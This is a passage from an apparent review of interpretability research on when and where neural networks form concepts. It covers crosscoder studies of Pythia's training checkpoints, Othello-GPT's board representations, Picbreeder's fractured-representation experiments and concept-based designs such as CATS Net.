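In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger and colleagues therefore asked newer models to write down their rules as well. When the models received the grids as text, some matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial patterns more often than people's did and captured the intended concept far less often. When the models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, although many of their rules were right and the models failed to apply them. Accuracy alone can thus overstate or understate how well a model grasps a concept.

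A model's written rule may describe a method the model did not use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition did. For example, a model that writes "remove the smallest shape" may have chosen the shape by its colour. To help find out, researchers could give the model new puzzles in which size and colour lead to different answers, or change the network's internal representation of colour and check whether its answer changes.

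## When concepts appear during training, and in which layers

Most of the studies so far examined networks that had finished training. Researchers can use saved checkpoints to find out when a concept appeared. McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero with probes, but a probe can track only a concept that somebody has named. To track other features as well, researchers use a dictionary that covers several checkpoints at once.

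### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint are hard to compare because the features in their dictionaries are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 300 in one is unrelated to feature 300 in the next. Researchers can pair up similar features afterwards, but some will have no partner even if the network hasn't changed, because dictionaries differ with the seed and the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for one language model with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million activations. After 5 million activations, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference, and after 50 million, 29% did. If a feature turns up only in the later checkpoint's dictionary, the network may have just learned it, or the earlier dictionary may have missed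 it.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for several layers, models or checkpoints. Researchers run the same text through every checkpoint. From all the resulting activations together, the crosscoder calculates a single activity for each feature, then uses it to reconstruct the activation at each checkpoint c:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ(1) · x(1) + wᵢ(2) · x(2) + … + bᵢ)

x̂(c) = b(c) + f₁d₁(c) + f₂d₂(c) + …

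Each feature keeps its number but has a separate direction dᵢ(c) at every checkpoint. Training minimizes

loss = Σ ‖x(c) − x̂(c)‖² + Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ(c)‖

The first sum runs over the checkpoints, and the second over checkpoints and features. In the autoencoder described earlier, every direction had length 1. Here the length can vary, and it measures how strongly a feature is present at a checkpoint. If a feature has an activity of 2, and its direction has length 0 at an early checkpoint and 1.5 at a late one, the penalty is 2 × 0 + 2 × 1.5 = 3. A longer direction at the early checkpoint would increase the penalty, so the length stays at 0 there unless increasing it improves the reconstruction at that checkpoint. If the penalty ignored length, training could reduce it to almost nothing by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

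### Grammatical agreement in three language models

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about 1 billion weights each. After "The keys", for example, a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is".

They trained each crosscoder on only two or three checkpoints, so they first looked for moments when the model changed a lot. In Pythia, accuracy rose from near 50%, the level of guessing, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. It then stayed about level until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but the activations in the middle layer kept changing. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off at 33 billion tokens, while its activations kept changing until 3 trillion.

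Each crosscoder had 16,384 features for the middle layer, most of which have little to do with agreement. To find the relevant ones, the researchers estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the right word would weaken without the feature:

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(right word)

indirect effect = m with the feature set to zero − m normally

Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2, so m is ln(0.2 / 0.6) = −1.1. If both words get 0.4 when the feature is set to zero, m becomes 0 and the effect is 1.1. Bayazit and colleagues approximated this effect from gradients instead of running the ablation for every feature. The approximation usually gives similar results, but it does not guarantee that the feature causes the behaviour.

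To compare checkpoints, they defined the relative indirect effect (RelIE). It is the size of the effect at one checkpoint, ignoring its sign, divided by the sum of the sizes at all the checkpoints:

RelIE(c) = |effect at c| / (|effect at 1| + |effect at 2| + |effect at 3|)

If a feature's effects are 0, 0.9 and 4.1, which add up to 5, its relative effects are 0, 0.18 and 0.82. A feature with effects a hundred times smaller would have the same relative effects. The researchers therefore described only the features with the ten largest effects at each checkpoint, after reading the texts that activated them most. The table gives the relative effects of some features in Pythia.

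| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

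Early features tended to detect word pieces or single words, while later ones detected classes of words. This is plausible, since a feature for "-ans" helps with "vans" but not with most other plurals. The 4-billion and 286-billion checkpoints shared many of the most important features, but each also had its own cluster. The model was about equally accurate at both checkpoints, so the accuracy curve does not show this later change.

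BLOOM learned from text in many languages, and at 6 billion tokens it often had separate features for each, such as one that detected the main verb only in English. The features that worked across languages at this stage were mainly for punctuation. By 341 billion tokens, the languages shared more of their ten most important features, especially English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, although the overlap among these four had dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens. Hindi shared fewer features with the others, mostly for punctuation and brackets. Hindi verbs can also agree with their objects, so the model may need different features for them.

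### Features across 32 checkpoints

With only three checkpoints, researchers can tell that a feature appeared between two of them, but not whether it appeared suddenly. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, again in the middle layer. Each training step covers about 2 million tokens, so step 1,000 corresponds to about 2 billion tokens.

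Some features existed before training, in the random weights, which fits Heap and colleagues' results with random networks. These features weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Feature directions turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions, and then rotated more slowly.

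These results depend on the length of a direction being a good measure of a feature's strength. To check this, the researchers trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probes tended to have smaller errors for features with longer directions (average correlation −0.87).

They also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features, from 1 for a single word to 5 for a theme that unites varied contexts. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31. The order was clearer when they used simple rules to identify particular types of feature. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which detect a repeated token and help predict what followed it last time, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because the known mechanism for induction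 uses information about preceding tokens.

A similar order appeared in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the model has to ignore the singular noun next to the verb. Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Ablating a few dozen features was enough to disrupt performance on this task.

The model's prediction error falls fastest before most of these features form. Ge and colleagues call this period the statistical learning phase and the next one the feature learning phase. They argue that in the first phase the model learns almost only how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. The error approaches the lowest level a model could reach with these frequencies alone.

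They looked for signs of superposition in the change between phases, using a measure from the toy models:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σ (uᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here uᵢ is feature i's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features j, including i itself. D is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and smaller for one that overlaps with them. In the pentagon of five features, each has

D = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4

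The total is 2, the number of neurons. In the smaller Pythia model, the total fell before the turning point, then rose to about 70% of the number of neurons in the layer. Ge and colleagues infer that training compresses the original features to make room for new ones. Pythia's true features are unknown, so the measure also depends on how well the crosscoder found them.

### When the output layer learns

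A language model may fail an agreement test even though its activations contain the right information. Its last set of weights, the readout, turns the final activation into a score for each token, and training has to adjust these weights too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the crosscoder to track the readout across training. This version reconstructs each token's readout weights at 32 checkpoints, so it needs no text, and its features are directions that groups of tokens share.

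In Pythia models of three sizes, the readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. Probes on the weights showed similar timing in the smallest model. By step 1,000, they could detect all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals.

By step 512 of training, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's final activation could already classify the subject of a simple sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still no better than guessing. Probes that received only the words of the prompt also stayed near chance, so the first probe was not just relying on the wording.

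The researchers then applied the finished model's readout to activations from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B. This changed the preferred verb after "The keys to the cabinet" from "is" to "are" and raised accuracy on the agreement test from 80% to 92.5%. But the activations and readout weights can rotate together during training. When the researchers rotated the final readout to fit the earlier one, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The probe is therefore better evidence for the delay than the readout swap is.

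A training experiment supports the idea that the readout learns on its own schedule. He and colleagues trained small models of 31 million weights that differed only in how fast the readout learned. They compared how accurately a probe and the model itself predicted how common the next token would be. The two accuracies became equal by step 1,024 in most runs, but only by step 2,048 in the run with the slowest readout. All the runs ended with nearly the same prediction error. Each setting was run only once. The readout also held 42% of the weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its effect may be smaller in larger models.

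### Whether the accounts of the stages agree

The three studies agree on the timing. Ge and colleagues' turning point comes at about 2 billion training tokens, and the readout changed most between about 1 and 3 billion. Both fall within the period when Bayazit and colleagues found that Pythia's agreement accuracy rose. This confirmation is weaker than it seems, because all three results come from Pythia models, which share their training data and schedule. In OLMo-2-7B, the readout changed most 1 to 3% of the way through the main training phase, but He and colleagues could not distinguish this peak from chance.

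The studies agree less about what the model knows before the turning point. If it had learned only which tokens follow which, it would have no information about "keys" by the time it reached "cabinet". But at step 512 the probe could already recover whether the subject was singular or plural, so the 6.9-billion-parameter model, at least, must have learned more than the frequencies of neighbouring words in the first phase. The two methods also have different standards. A probe succeeds if it finds one useful direction, whereas a crosscoder includes a feature only if it improves the reconstruction enough to justify the penalty. The studies also examined different layers, one the middle layer and the other the last.

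*Features have life history. And we should care*, by Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), suggests another reason why researchers date features differently. The team trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models, then matched features active on the same tokens. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of the later checkpoints, and more than half of these were present by step 1,000. By then, the features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were little closer to their final ones than random directions would be. A researcher who looks at what activates a feature will therefore date it earlier than one who waits for its direction to settle or for the model's output to improve.

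Persistent features need not be concepts in the ordinary sense. Stecher and colleagues had a language model describe all 51 persistent features in the smaller model. Removing the 32 with reasonably clear descriptions barely changed the model's prediction error. Removing the other 19, many of which responded to damaged characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, raised the error by 0.91 from a normal level of about 2.9. That estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 0.06 to 2.55), but the result is a reason not to assume that the first persistent features are the model's basic concepts.

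### What the checkpoint studies may miss

Bayazit and colleagues could reconstruct most activations well, but crosscoders for checkpoints far apart in training had more dead features and somewhat larger errors. Features from early checkpoints were also harder to interpret. The apparent progress from word pieces to grammatical classes could therefore be partly an effect of the method, if early activations already contain grammatical classes that the crosscoder fails to separate.

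A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well but miss features that affect the model's output. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven models into components and tested them at eight checkpoints. They typically kept 73% of the components when selecting them to reconstruct the activations, but only 6.6% when selecting them to preserve the model's predictions, and accuracy with the smaller set fell by just 0.8 percentage points. A crosscoder may therefore use much of its dictionary to represent variation that hardly affects the output, and miss a weak early feature that does affect it.

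The range of models and tasks is also narrow. These crosscoders covered models of at most about 7 billion weights, and their memory use grows with every added checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints by accuracy on grammar, so they could have missed concepts that develop at other times. Grammatical agreement is easy to test because it occurs constantly in text and has a right answer. A model may learn a rarer and vaguer concept, such as envy, on quite a different schedule.

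### From edges to objects

The order in which concepts appear during training need not match their order across layers. The best-known claim about layers is that image classifiers detect edges in early layers, parts such as wheels in later ones, and whole objects in the last. Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of AlexNet's filters provided much of the evidence for this. The design of a convolutional network also makes it likely, because a filter in the first layer covers too few pixels to detect a whole car, and each later layer combines results from a larger area.

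The claim is true as a general trend, but later layers can keep the kinds of concepts found in earlier ones while adding new kinds. For example, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 had neurons for materials and colours as well as objects, and Buckner noted that deep layers can still encode position.

### Layers in language models

Standard language models have no comparable limit on distance, since their first layer can combine information from words far apart, but their layers still show a rough order. Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on all 12 layers of the smaller Pythia model and found that most features in the first two layers existed from the start of training. This fits earlier findings that these layers mainly represent single tokens.

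Stecher and colleagues found the following among their persistent features in the same model, counting layers from 0:

- in layer 2, word endings, file extensions and damaged characters, with some connecting words;
- in layer 5, phrases from legal notices and nouns about causes;
- in layer 8, words that open a sentence and frame what follows, such as "However" and "If".

Layer 8 had only six such features and layer 11 had none, so this is a small sample. Heap and colleagues' entropy measure rose from layer to layer in trained models, which is consistent with the same conclusion.

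The order from simple to complex stops before the output. Bayazit and colleagues chose the middle layer because earlier studies had found the most general grammatical information there, including patterns common to several languages. Layers near the beginning depend more on the exact input, and layers near the end depend more on the word the model is about to produce.

### Concept trees

Tian, He and colleagues (2025), in *MindCraft*, tried to find the layer at which a language model begins to treat two concepts differently. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and changed one word at a time, for example "powerful" to "powerless" in a sentence about a leader. The method has four steps:

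1. Run both versions of the text and record the "value" vector of the last token in each layer. This is the list of numbers that the token makes available to the attention mechanism.
2. Express each vector in terms of the main directions of the weights that produce it, and keep the ten largest entries.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two versions.
4. Take the first layer where the similarity falls below 0.9 as the branching layer.

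With two entries instead of ten, the versions might give (3, 1) and (3, 2) in one layer, which have a similarity of 11 / (√10 × √13) = 0.96. If the next layer gives (3, 1) and (1, 3), the similarity falls to 6 / 10 = 0.6, and the versions branch at that layer. When the researchers repeated this for several words in a text, the branching layers formed a "concept tree", with the earliest splits nearest the root.

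Tian and colleagues drew trees for six texts on subjects such as medicine, physics and politics. In a text about a diabetes patient, the names of treatments and diseases branched in earlier layers than the month of the test. In another, changing 2024 to 2025 made a difference at an earlier layer when the prompt added that the year was extremely important. They conclude that the tree reflects how important a concept is in context. They also found little relation between the branching layer and how far apart two words were before the first layer. The overall correlation was −0.22, which could easily be chance, although one of the six texts had a strong correlation of −0.84.

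These tests don't fully support the conclusion. The changed word is usually not the last token, so the branching layer may be where information about that word reaches the end of the text, rather than where the model forms the concept. The extra sentence about the year also put both years close to the end, which alone could make the branching appear in an earlier layer. A cut-off other than 0.9 could also change the order of the branches.

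A difference between activations may also have no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps changed the output, so they are better evidence of an order across layers. Researchers could likewise swap "powerful" and "powerless" at the proposed branching layer and check whether the model's description of the leader changes.

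## Training networks on data whose concepts are known

Räz suggested testing methods on datasets whose intermediate concepts already have labels. Some researchers go further and generate the data themselves. They choose a few factors, such as the size and colour of a shape or the rules of a game, write a program that produces examples from them, and train a network on the examples alone. Then they check which factors the network represents and when in training it starts to represent them. "Toy Models of Superposition" used this approach with made-up features.

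### Hinton's family trees

Geoffrey Hinton's network from 1986 is an early example. He drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. The trees gave 104 facts, such as that Colin's father is James. He trained the network to output the relative when given a person and a relationship. Each person had a separate input neuron, so the input didn't show anyone's family or generation.

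Information about the person had to pass through a layer of six neurons. After training on 100 of the facts, one of these neurons mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded their branch of the family. These properties help with the task. For example, if Colin is in the youngest generation, his father must be in the middle one, which rules out half of the 24 people. People in the same position in the two trees also had similar activations, so the network could use much of what it had learned about one family for the other.

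The network completed the four remaining facts correctly. That is a tiny test, and a layer of six neurons for 24 people pushes a network towards representing people by the properties they share. Still, Hinton had not labelled anyone's generation or branch, so the network must have learned them from the facts.

### Reading an Othello board from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the board game Othello to test whether a language model learns anything about the process that produces its text. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to enclose some of the opponent's discs in a line, and these discs change colour. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, such as "C5", and the model had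 to predict the next one without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

The trained model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorized the games, Li and colleagues trained another model, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This model made an illegal prediction only 0.02% of the time.

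The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, hardly better than on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks themselves, had error rates as low as 1.7%. On the random network, their error stayed above 25%, so the probes alone do not explain the low error on the trained network.

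To check whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones as errors. The predictions had 2.68 errors per position on average without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well, with 0.06 errors, on boards that no legal game can produce, for which the model could not have memorized the right moves.

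### The dispute over a linear code

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. This was a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, because the board was one of the few cases where researchers knew exactly what to look for. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found a linear code in the same model by changing the probe's labels (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). The model plays both sides in turn, so they trained the probe to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move.

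| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Suppose the activations encode separately whether a disc is "mine" and whether the move number is odd. A linear probe adds a to its score if the disc is mine and b if the move is odd, and answers "black" if the score is above a cut-off c. On odd moves my discs are black, and on even moves they are white. The four cases are:

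- mine, odd: black, with a score of a + b
- yours, even: black, with a score of 0
- mine, even: white, with a score of a
- yours, odd: white, with a score of b

The two black scores must both be above c, so their sum is more than 2c. The two white scores must both be below c, so their sum is less than 2c. But both sums equal a + b, so no linear probe can get all four cases right. A nonlinear probe can combine the two pieces of information. The linear probes presumably reached 75% because empty squares are easy to tell from occupied ones.

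Nanda and colleagues could change the model's representation of the board by adding the new "mine" or "yours" direction to its activations. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello model.

Researchers who had tested only for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network's code was nonlinear, even though they had generated all the data themselves. Researchers can know the factors behind the data without knowing how the network divides them up.

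### The board is only part of the explanation

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found exceptions. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, and this became more common towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a cruder rule may be enough. Changing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model seems to use both methods.

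Later studies repeated the main result with other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned similar features of the board. Using a method that needed no labelled boards, they could recover the board with up to 99% accuracy.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on two games at once. In one pair, the games had the same rules, but the names of the squares were scrambled in one of them. The model learned one structure for both games, as Hinton's network did for its two families. Probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after the researchers rotated one set to fit the other. Fitting a rotation this way also brings random directions to 0.68, so the researchers got more convincing evidence by rotating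 the model's activations. When they did this before the last layer, the model received moves in the ordinary notation and predicted legal moves in the scrambled one almost perfectly.

Other pairs had different rules. In one variant, the player removes enclosed discs instead of flipping them. Directions from ordinary Othello still changed the board in the variant nearly as well as the variant's own directions.

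A model can also represent the board without using it when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested this by briefly training Othello models on small sets of games with random answers attached. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a model that relied on the board should tend to give the same answer for games that reach the same board. The models did not use the board in this way, although nearly all their moves in the original task were legal.

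### Many tasks and shared directions

Othello-GPT's board directions work across many positions. In 2023, the neuroscientists W. Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi studied what kind of training leads to such general directions. They scrambled a few hidden variables into a complicated input and trained networks to answer yes-or-no questions about the variables. If the variables were size and brightness, one question might be whether their sum exceeds 1, and another whether size exceeds brightness.

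A network that has to answer only one yes-or-no question can sort its inputs into two groups and ignore everything else about them. Each additional question needs another flat boundary in the same layer. One arrangement that works for all the questions represents size along one direction and brightness along another, so a new question of this type needs only a new boundary.

Johnston and Fusi tested for this arrangement by training a classifier on activations from one part of the input range and applying it to another. The classifier did well once the networks had learned roughly as many tasks as there were hidden variables. The networks could also learn new tasks from few examples. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a network receives rewards instead of correct answers. Chawla and colleagues cite a similar result from 2025, in which agents that learned several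 tasks represented the hidden variables along perpendicular directions.

Questions that divide the variables with a flat boundary favour an arrangement in which flat boundaries work, but other types of question might not favour it.

### The order in which image generators learn concepts

In 2024, Core Francisco Park and colleagues tracked how an image-generating network learned two concepts, size and color. The training pictures showed circles that were large or small and red or blue, each with a description of both properties. They left out one of the four combinations, small blue circles, and tested throughout training whether the network could produce it.

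The researchers found that how fast the generator learned a concept depended on how much the picture changed with it, which they called the concept signal. When the two colours were very different and the two sizes nearly the same, the generator learned colour first. When they reversed this, it learned size first. In this experiment, then, the order depended on the data, not on which concept people would find simpler.

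When the researchers asked for the missing combination early in training, the generator produced something close to one of the combinations in the training pictures. Later its outputs shifted quite suddenly towards small blue circles. At about that time, Park and colleagues could already get correct pictures by changing the internal representation of the request, or by asking for a more extreme blue than any in the training data, but an ordinary request worked only later. They concluded that the generator first becomes able to combine the concepts, then learns to connect this ability with the request.

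This is a useful warning about tests that rely on prompts, because a wrong answer does not show that the network lacks the ability. A picture with two properties is a very simple case, though, and Park and colleagues only hypothesized that the result extends to other generative models.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

All these experiments test whether a factor is represented somewhere in the network. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, ask whether the network represents it once and reuses that representation everywhere. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to split one concept into separate mechanisms, which also interfere with unrelated abilities. For example, a network might count bricks and apples by different methods, each of which depends partly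 on the objects. In the ideal case, a unified factored representation, it would count any object by the same method.

Kumar and colleagues draw their evidence from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network produced each picture by taking the position of each pixel and outputting its colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and an evolutionary program made random changes to their networks, sometimes adding neurons. One line of pictures led to a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layers, gave it random weights and trained it on the skull's pixels until it drew a practically identical picture.

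Each neuron's activations in these networks also form a picture, with one value for each pixel. In the evolved network, these pictures had left-right symmetry from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the pictures were irregular patchworks in all 12 hidden layers, and symmetry appeared only in the output. The researchers then varied one weight at a time. Single weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or closed one eye, while those in the copy distorted the whole skull. The results were similar for images of a butterfly and an apple.

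The patchwork might look disorganized only because the researchers examined single neurons, as in Bau and colleagues' experiment with rotated layers. To check this, Kumar and colleagues also looked at the main directions of variation in the activations and changed the weights in random directions, but the copy still seemed fractured.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two networks can agree on all observed data but disagree once someone intervenes on them. Tests of output alone cannot detect this difference. Neither can a probe for one factor, since it may succeed even when the network represents that concept several times.

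The cause of the difference is less clear. The trained copy had to reproduce only one picture, and a general rule about skulls would not have helped with that. The evolved network came from a long series of pictures, and symmetry had appeared long before the skull. People had also chosen each picture partly for what they could breed from it. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary program produced much more bloated networks when given a fixed target picture. This suggests the fixed target matters more than the training algorithm. They leave open whether a network trained on many skulls would discover symmetry.

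For large models, the only evidence was hints from their behaviour. GPT-3, an older language model, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace particular numbers in a list but failed when the list consisted of words. These failures fit the hypothesis, but they could have other causes. For example, the words formed a sentence, so changing one could make the rest ungrammatical.

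### Replies to the skull experiment

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that ordinary training can partly organize a network. When they kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network and retrained its other weights, many of the new neurons were symmetrical. They also started from a fully connected network and repeatedly removed neurons whose activations were very similar to another neuron's in the same layer, retraining after each round. In one case, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns.

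To measure the result, they changed each remaining weight slightly and had an AI model judge whether the picture still showed a skull. A weight passes if it did, and the score is the share of weights that pass. Three standard methods of removing weights scored 0, even with the same number of weights left, while the new method always scored above 0. The number of layers at which it worked best differed from picture to picture. The score's weakness is that a weight that does nothing would also pass, so the pictures of the neurons are important supporting evidence.

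Two members of the original team looked for practical consequences. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied why networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones. They built a network by hand for the function

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A later weight k multiplies this sum, so changing k from 1 to 0.5 halves the slope on both sides of zero. A network that has learned the two sides separately has no such weight.

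Lehman and Stanley trained both kinds of network using only positive values of x, moving the slope in small steps from 1 to 0.25 and back. After 20 cycles, they measured the error for negative values. The hand-built network had forgotten much less than the ordinary one. It lost some of this advantage when the slope changed in one big step, and it did worse than the ordinary network when the new target was a sawtooth wave, which does not fit the hand-built network's structure.

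The evolved pictures gave similar results. The researchers repeatedly trained networks to open and close the skull's mouth, training on pixels from only part of the picture. The evolved network kept the rest of the skull intact over 30 cycles, while the ordinary networks gradually spoiled it. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side, every network forgot a lot. The researchers had made the mouth-opening pictures by varying a weight in the evolved network, which might have given that network an unfair advantage. But it also did better on changes made with an image-editing program, such as a smaller nose, although not every edit worked equally well.

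These replies make the hypothesis more precise by adding that the benefit depends on whether the new task fits the old structure. They still concern tiny networks, and most of the organized ones came from Picbreeder or were designed by hand.

### CATS Net

Some researchers design networks to form concepts as separate objects. Guo, Chen and colleagues describe one such network, CATS Net, in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (*Nature Computational Science*, 2026). Each concept in CATS Net is a list of 20 numbers that the network can receive as an input. The network has two modules. The task-solving module receives features of a picture and answers yes or no. The concept-abstraction module receives the 20 numbers and uses them to adjust the task-solving module, so that the list for "apple" turns that module into an apple detector.

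The adjustment is a multiplication, entry by entry. If the picture features are (1, 2, 3, 4) and the signal from the concept module is (−0.3, 1.2, −0.1, −0.4), the result is

(1 × −0.3, 2 × 1.2, 3 × −0.1, 4 × −0.4) = (−0.3, 2.4, −0.3, −1.6)

The concept strengthens the second feature and reverses the sign of the others. Training alternates between changing the weights of the two modules and the lists for the concepts. On new photographs from 1,000 ImageNet categories, accuracy ranged from 86% to 100% across categories, compared with 50% for guessing.

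Learned lists mattered most in small networks. With one layer per module, accuracy was 79% with fixed random lists and 95% with lists the network could adjust. With three layers, random lists gave 94%, so a larger network can largely make up for a poor set of concepts.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether one network could pass a concept to another. They trained a teacher network on 100 categories and a student network on 99 of them. A third network learned to translate the teacher's lists into the student's. The researchers then translated the teacher's list for the missing category and gave it to the student, without changing the student's weights. Across 100 teacher-student pairs, the student recognized the new category with an average accuracy of 73%. Lists derived from word2vec gave a similar accuracy for unfamiliar categories, 75%.

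The resemblance to human concepts is weaker. When Guo and colleagues averaged 30 networks, the distances between concepts correlated at 0.29 with distances derived from human similarity judgments. For single networks, the correlation was typically below 0.1. The correlation with activity in a visual area of the brain was 0.04, though noise in the recordings limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.25.

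CATS Net took its image features from ResNet50, a network that had already been trained on images and could probably tell many of the categories apart. The experiment therefore shows more about how a system can compress categories into short lists and exchange them than about how it discovers them. Guo and colleagues add that the experiment mainly covers concrete concepts, and that abstract ones such as "justice" or "freedom" would be harder because they have no clear visual example.

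### Language models designed around concepts

For a position paper, Shani sorted methods that developers could use to build concepts into language models by the stage at which the concepts are added and by whether they come from the model or from people. The methods are examples, not a full survey.

| Stage | Concepts from the model | Concepts from people |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Predict a meaning that several wordings share | Add knowledge about people, places or word meanings |
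| Architecture | Compute with explicit representations of concepts | Connect layers to a database of related concepts |
| Producing an answer | Group possible next words by meaning | Use such a database to guide the reasoning |
| After training | Find features with a sparse autoencoder | Check the answer against such a database |

Changing the training goal takes comparatively few resources. Normally a model gets no credit for predicting "mum" if the next word in the text is "mother", but with a concept-level goal both could count as correct. Shani reports that such training brings some gains in robustness and agreement with people, though the inside of the model remains just as hard to read.

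The best-known change to the network's architecture is the concept bottleneck, in which the network first predicts a set of concepts and then bases its answer on them. A bird classifier might predict the beak shape and wing colour before the species, so a person could correct a wrong beak shape and get a new answer. In some versions people have to choose the concepts, and a poor choice may remove distinctions that the network needs.

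No shared benchmark compares these approaches. Even an explicit concept may be little more than a label that goes with certain inputs, and Shani notes that none of the designs guarantees that concepts combine by reusable rules. Changing the random seed is one test researchers could apply to both designed and discovered concepts.

### Which results apply to large models

The Othello finding with the most support elsewhere is that a network trained to predict sequences can learn to represent the situation they describe. Chawla and colleagues cite similar results for models trained on chess games, and for language models' representations of space and time. But most text doesn't describe anything as definite as the state of a board after each move. Researchers can test a language model's representation of a city's location much more easily than its representation of an argument.

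Park and colleagues found that an image generator had an ability before it could use it on request. Pythia showed a partly similar delay, in which a probe could recognize plural subjects before the model chose the right verbs. The causes may differ, since the image generator had trouble with the request and Pythia probably had trouble with the output. There is less evidence that concept signal determines the order of learning in large models. In natural text, a concept's frequency, its usefulness for prediction and its connections with other concepts vary together, so researchers can't change one of them alone as easily as they can change the colour of a circle.

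Language models are trained on only one task, predicting the next token, but doing this for different texts requires different knowledge. This one task could plausibly have the same effect as Johnston and Fusi's many tasks. Their result does not establish this, because they chose the tasks and knew the variables.

Evidence on fractured concepts in large models is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for "opposite" worked across languages, as a unified concept should. Kumar and colleagues cite the way the same model adds numbers as an example of fractured heuristics, but its two paths handle different parts of the calculation, so they are not clearly two copies of one mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps test for unified concepts more directly, because changing a unified concept once should change every answer that depends on it. Many of the swaps failed, though possibly because the directions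 were imprecise.

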